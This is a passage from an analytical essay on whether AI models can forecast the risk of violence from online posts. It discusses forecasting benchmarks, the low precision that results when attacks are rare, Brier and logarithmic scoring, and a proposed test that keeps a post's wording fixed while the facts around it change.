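| GPT-4o | Country, dates and three monthly event counts | .168 |

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least English-language news coverage per violent event. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, and missed all five escalations there. Both models seem to have based their predictions on the country's reputation instead of conditions in that month. A moderation model that treated towns this way would rate every angry post from a town known for violence as dangerous, and would miss any dangerous post from a quiet town.

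The comparison favours the regression, however. It had learned from 968 earlier cases, and its inputs included recent deaths, the measure that defines the correct answer. The models had no examples and received only counts of events, so adding facts may have lowered their scores partly because the facts were of the wrong kind. Both models are also old.

Newer systems forecast much better. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. ForecastBench is an ongoing test on real future events that takes some of its questions from ACLED, a database of political violence and protest. In preliminary results, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on questions generated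 from databases.

*Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the forecasters worked largely alone. It also notes that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an earlier model, correlated at .994 with the prediction-market prices it was shown, so the top systems may also be copying the market. Copying would not help with incitement, because there is no betting market on whether a crowd will attack a particular hostel tonight. The Institute plans a new round with superforecasters, which would settle the complaint about dates.

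*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) came closer to the conditions of a sudden crisis by testing models on the Middle East war that began in February 2026, after the models' training had ended. At 11 points in the war's first days, each model received only news published up to then and answered questions, 42 in all, about the probability of specific developments. The models reasoned more reliably about economics and logistics than about politically ambiguous situations with many actors.

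In one of their examples, Gemini 3.1 Flash gave a markedly higher probability than the other models that Britain would join the war directly, apparently because opposition politicians were loudly demanding it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave more weight to the withdrawal of Royal Navy ships from the Gulf. A model assessing incitement must likewise distinguish how loudly people call for violence from whether anyone has the means to commit it.

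These results make it plausible that a good model could estimate the chance of violence in a country or a city. But the tests were at the scale of countries, wars and months, and none measured how much a single post adds to the risk in one town over the next few hours.

### One million violent posts

Even a very good classifier would be wrong about most of the posts it flagged, because attacks are rare. If 100 out of 1,000,000 posts with violent language precede an attack, a classifier that finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would flag 90 posts correctly and 9,999 incorrectly.

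| | Precede an attack | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Its precision is 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9 per cent. For half of its flags to be correct at the same recall, it could make only 90 false alarms, which means cutting its false-positive rate from 1 per cent to about 0.009 per cent. No result in the research on speech and violence suggests that this is achievable. The 0.9 per cent figure may also be too high, because the example counts every post that precedes an attack as a success, even if the attacker never saw it.

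Incitement law concerns the risk at the time of the speech and does not require a forecast of a particular attack, so a figure of 0.9 per cent does not make the task hopeless. Police are likewise right to stop drunk drivers, even though most get home without hitting anyone. In the example, a flagged post has a 1 in 112 chance of preceding an attack, against 1 in 10,000 for violent posts in general. A classifier that reports "1 in 112" is correct about the flagged posts as a group, including the 9,999 that no attack followed.

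Whether 1 in 112 is enough depends on what happens to the speaker. That rate could easily justify sending 10,089 posts to human reviewers or not recommending them for a few hours. But a 1 in 112 chance of violence would be hard to describe as "likely" under *Brandenburg*, and a court that imprisoned everyone who wrote these posts would, on these figures, be punishing 9,999 people whose posts preceded no violence. Low precision is therefore a much stronger objection to using such a score as proof of likelihood in a criminal trial than to using it to decide which posts people should review first.

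### Outcomes or experts as the standard

One way to check the "1 in 112" estimate is to look at what happened afterwards. This doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but attacks are rare, so there is little data. If the estimate is right, about nine of 1,000 flagged posts should precede an attack, but chance alone could make it three or 15.

Attributing an attack to a post is harder still. A rioter may have read hundreds of posts or just gone along with a friend. If people also post to justify violence that has already begun, as in the loop that Munk and Ahmad describe, some posts that appear just before an attack are reactions to an earlier attack.

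Responding to a post can also change whether violence follows. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) found that Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which fines platforms that fail to remove hateful posts, reduced anti-refugee hate crimes by 1 per cent for each standard deviation of exposure to far-right social media. They found that the law worked partly by making it harder for perpetrators to coordinate, and that it did not change attitudes towards refugees. Suppose that a company removes all the flagged posts in the earlier example and prevents half of the attacks that would have followed. Only 45 of the 10,089 posts now precede an attack, and the classifier's measured precision drops to 0.45 per cent because the removals worked. The German effect is small, so removal alone may not distort results this much, but stationing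 police outside a hostel could.

Scoring a prediction also requires a deadline for the outcome. Li and colleagues gave each event at least a week to happen and counted it as "no" if it had not, but warned that some of those answers meant "not yet". For imminence, the deadline itself is in dispute. Flagging a post made six days before an attack would count as a correct warning with a one-week deadline but as a false alarm with a two-day one.

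The other standard is expert judgment. Experts can assess any post, including one that the police or a moderator dealt with in time. But they disagree, as Meta and the Oversight Board did over the two images from the UK riots.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened, may also affect experts who know the outcome. The inspectors who criticised the police for underestimating the risk knew that riots had followed, and so did the Board when it called the chance of more violence "significant". The "low" grading in spring 2024 was not necessarily a mistake. If the police grade 20 periods as "low" and one turns violent, the grade may still describe all 20 quite well. Judging its accuracy would require examining the other 19 periods too, but nobody inspects them.

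Outcomes are therefore better for checking large groups of forecasts, and expert judgments are better for comparing individual situations, provided the experts record them before they learn what happened.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. Of the towns given a 20 per cent chance of a riot, about one in five should have one. Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster can achieve it by giving every town the average riot rate, which doesn't show which towns are at greater risk.

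The Brier score also rewards distinguishing cases that turn violent from those that don't. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so 0 is perfect and lower is better. Suppose ten towns have protests this weekend and two of the protests, in towns A and B, turn violent.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 20 per cent for every town | 0.160 |
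| 70 per cent for towns A, B and C, and 5 per cent for the rest | 0.069 |
| 100 per cent for towns A, B and C, and 0 for the rest | 0.100 |
| 0 for every town | 0.200 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but doesn't tell the police where to go. The second does best. The third picked the same three towns as the second, but it was certain about town C, which stayed calm, and was penalized a full point before averaging.

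Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that in April 2026 superforecasters scored about 0.039 on ForecastBench's market questions and the best AI scored about 0.059. A useless program that assigned zero risk to each of the million violent posts would score 0.0001, which looks far better than either. ForecastBench adjusts for question difficulty partly for this reason.

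When events are this rare, even a skilled classifier barely improves the Brier score. Assigning every post a risk of 1 in 10,000 gives a score of 0.00009999. Using the classifier's flags to assign 1 in 112 to flagged posts and about 1 in 99,000 to the rest improves the score by less than 1 per cent, even though the flagged posts include 90 of the 100 that matter.

A logarithmic score shows the difference more clearly. It takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecaster who calls an event almost impossible receives a very large penalty if it occurs. On the same million posts, the flags reduce the total penalty by about 37 per cent. A company that reported only Brier scores could therefore make a useful classifier look worthless or a worthless one look excellent.

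### A test that keeps the words fixed

The experiments that added context to classifiers never changed the danger around a post while keeping its words the same. A fair test of the four views would keep the wording fixed, change one fact about the situation, and check whether the model's risk estimate moved in the same direction as the experts'.

A small version could use 60 posts from crises that began after the model's training data ended. Twenty would be explicit calls to violence, 20 would use ambiguous phrases such as "get them out", and 20 would be angry but peaceful. Each would come with a dated record of the speaker, the audience and the place, limited to what people knew at the time. Li and colleagues cite research showing that models cannot reliably pretend not to know an outcome, so telling a model to ignore what it knows about a past event is not enough. The model also should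 not search the web during the test, since the articles it retrieves could reveal what happened later. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes studies in which this may have happened.

| Version of the post | Items |
|---|---|
| Text alone | 60 |
| Text with the original record | 60 |
| Speaker changes from a stranger to a trusted local organiser, or the reverse | 60 |
| Audience moves from nearby to far away, or the reverse | 60 |
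| Violence occurred nearby last night, or did not | 60 |
| The next gathering is tonight, or next week | 60 |
| An irrelevant fact changes, such as the colour of the speaker's profile picture | 60 |
| A prejudicial fact changes, such as the followers' religion | 60 |
| Total | 480 |

Four of twelve experts on local conflict, policing and moderation would assess each post, so each expert would handle 20 posts. They would first decide from the text alone whether to remove the post. They would then rank the original record and the four relevant changes by how likely violence was and, separately, by how soon it would come, and say whether they would remove the post in each situation. Rankings are easier to compare than probabilities, because one expert may say 5 per cent and another 20 per cent for the same level of risk. The experts should not know how the real crisis turned out, which probably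 means choosing people from other countries or collecting their answers while the crisis is still going on.

Five situations make ten pairs per post, or 600 pairs in all. Researchers would keep the pairs on which at least three of the four experts agreed and count how often the model ordered a pair as those experts did. Guessing would get 50 per cent right. If 400 pairs remained, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, or somewhat more because pairs from the same post are related. Researchers should also compare the model's result with how often one expert agrees with the other three, since no model can be expected to match experts better than they match each other.

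The irrelevant and prejudicial changes need no ranking, because they should not affect the model's rating. Language models' ratings vary a little from one run to the next, so researchers would run each item five times and check whether these changes moved the average by more than that variation. Nemkova's results are a reason to include a similar control for place names, for example by replacing the name of a notorious town with that of an obscure one.

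This part of the test can't be scored against outcomes, because most of the situations never happened. A second part could be, if it asked about places instead of posts. For 200 towns over ten days of a new crisis, the model would estimate the chance of violence in the next 24 hours, once with local posts in its input and once without. If violence broke out on 3 per cent of these 2,000 town-days, 60 would be violent. The model should at least beat a simple rule, such as expecting violence wherever it occurred the day before. If adding the posts improved the logarithmic score, speech would contain information about the risk that the news did not. The experts could forecast a random 600 of the town-days, but only about 18 of those would be violent, so the comparison would be rough.

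| View | Results that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Text cannot settle the risk | Experts agree on the rankings and often reverse their text-only decision once they know the facts |
| Text is often enough | Experts keep their text-only decision in nearly every situation, at least for explicit calls |
| Models can judge the risk given the facts | The model matches the experts about as well as they match one another, ignores the control facts and beats the simple rule |
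| People should set the risk | Experts agree and beat the simple rule, while the model is near 50 per cent or reacts to prejudicial facts |

The first two results could both occur, because text may be enough to judge explicit calls but not ambiguous phrases. The researchers should therefore report each group of 20 posts separately and set their thresholds in advance. For example, they could count reversals on fewer than one post in ten as evidence that text alone is enough.

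The test could also go against all four views. If the experts disagreed about most pairs, and neither they nor the model could beat the simple rule, there would be little sign that anyone could estimate the likelihood of violence beyond saying that it is higher where violence has just happened. A court could still ask whether words were capable of causing harm, as German courts do, but it would have no good evidence for ranking posts by their chance of causing it.
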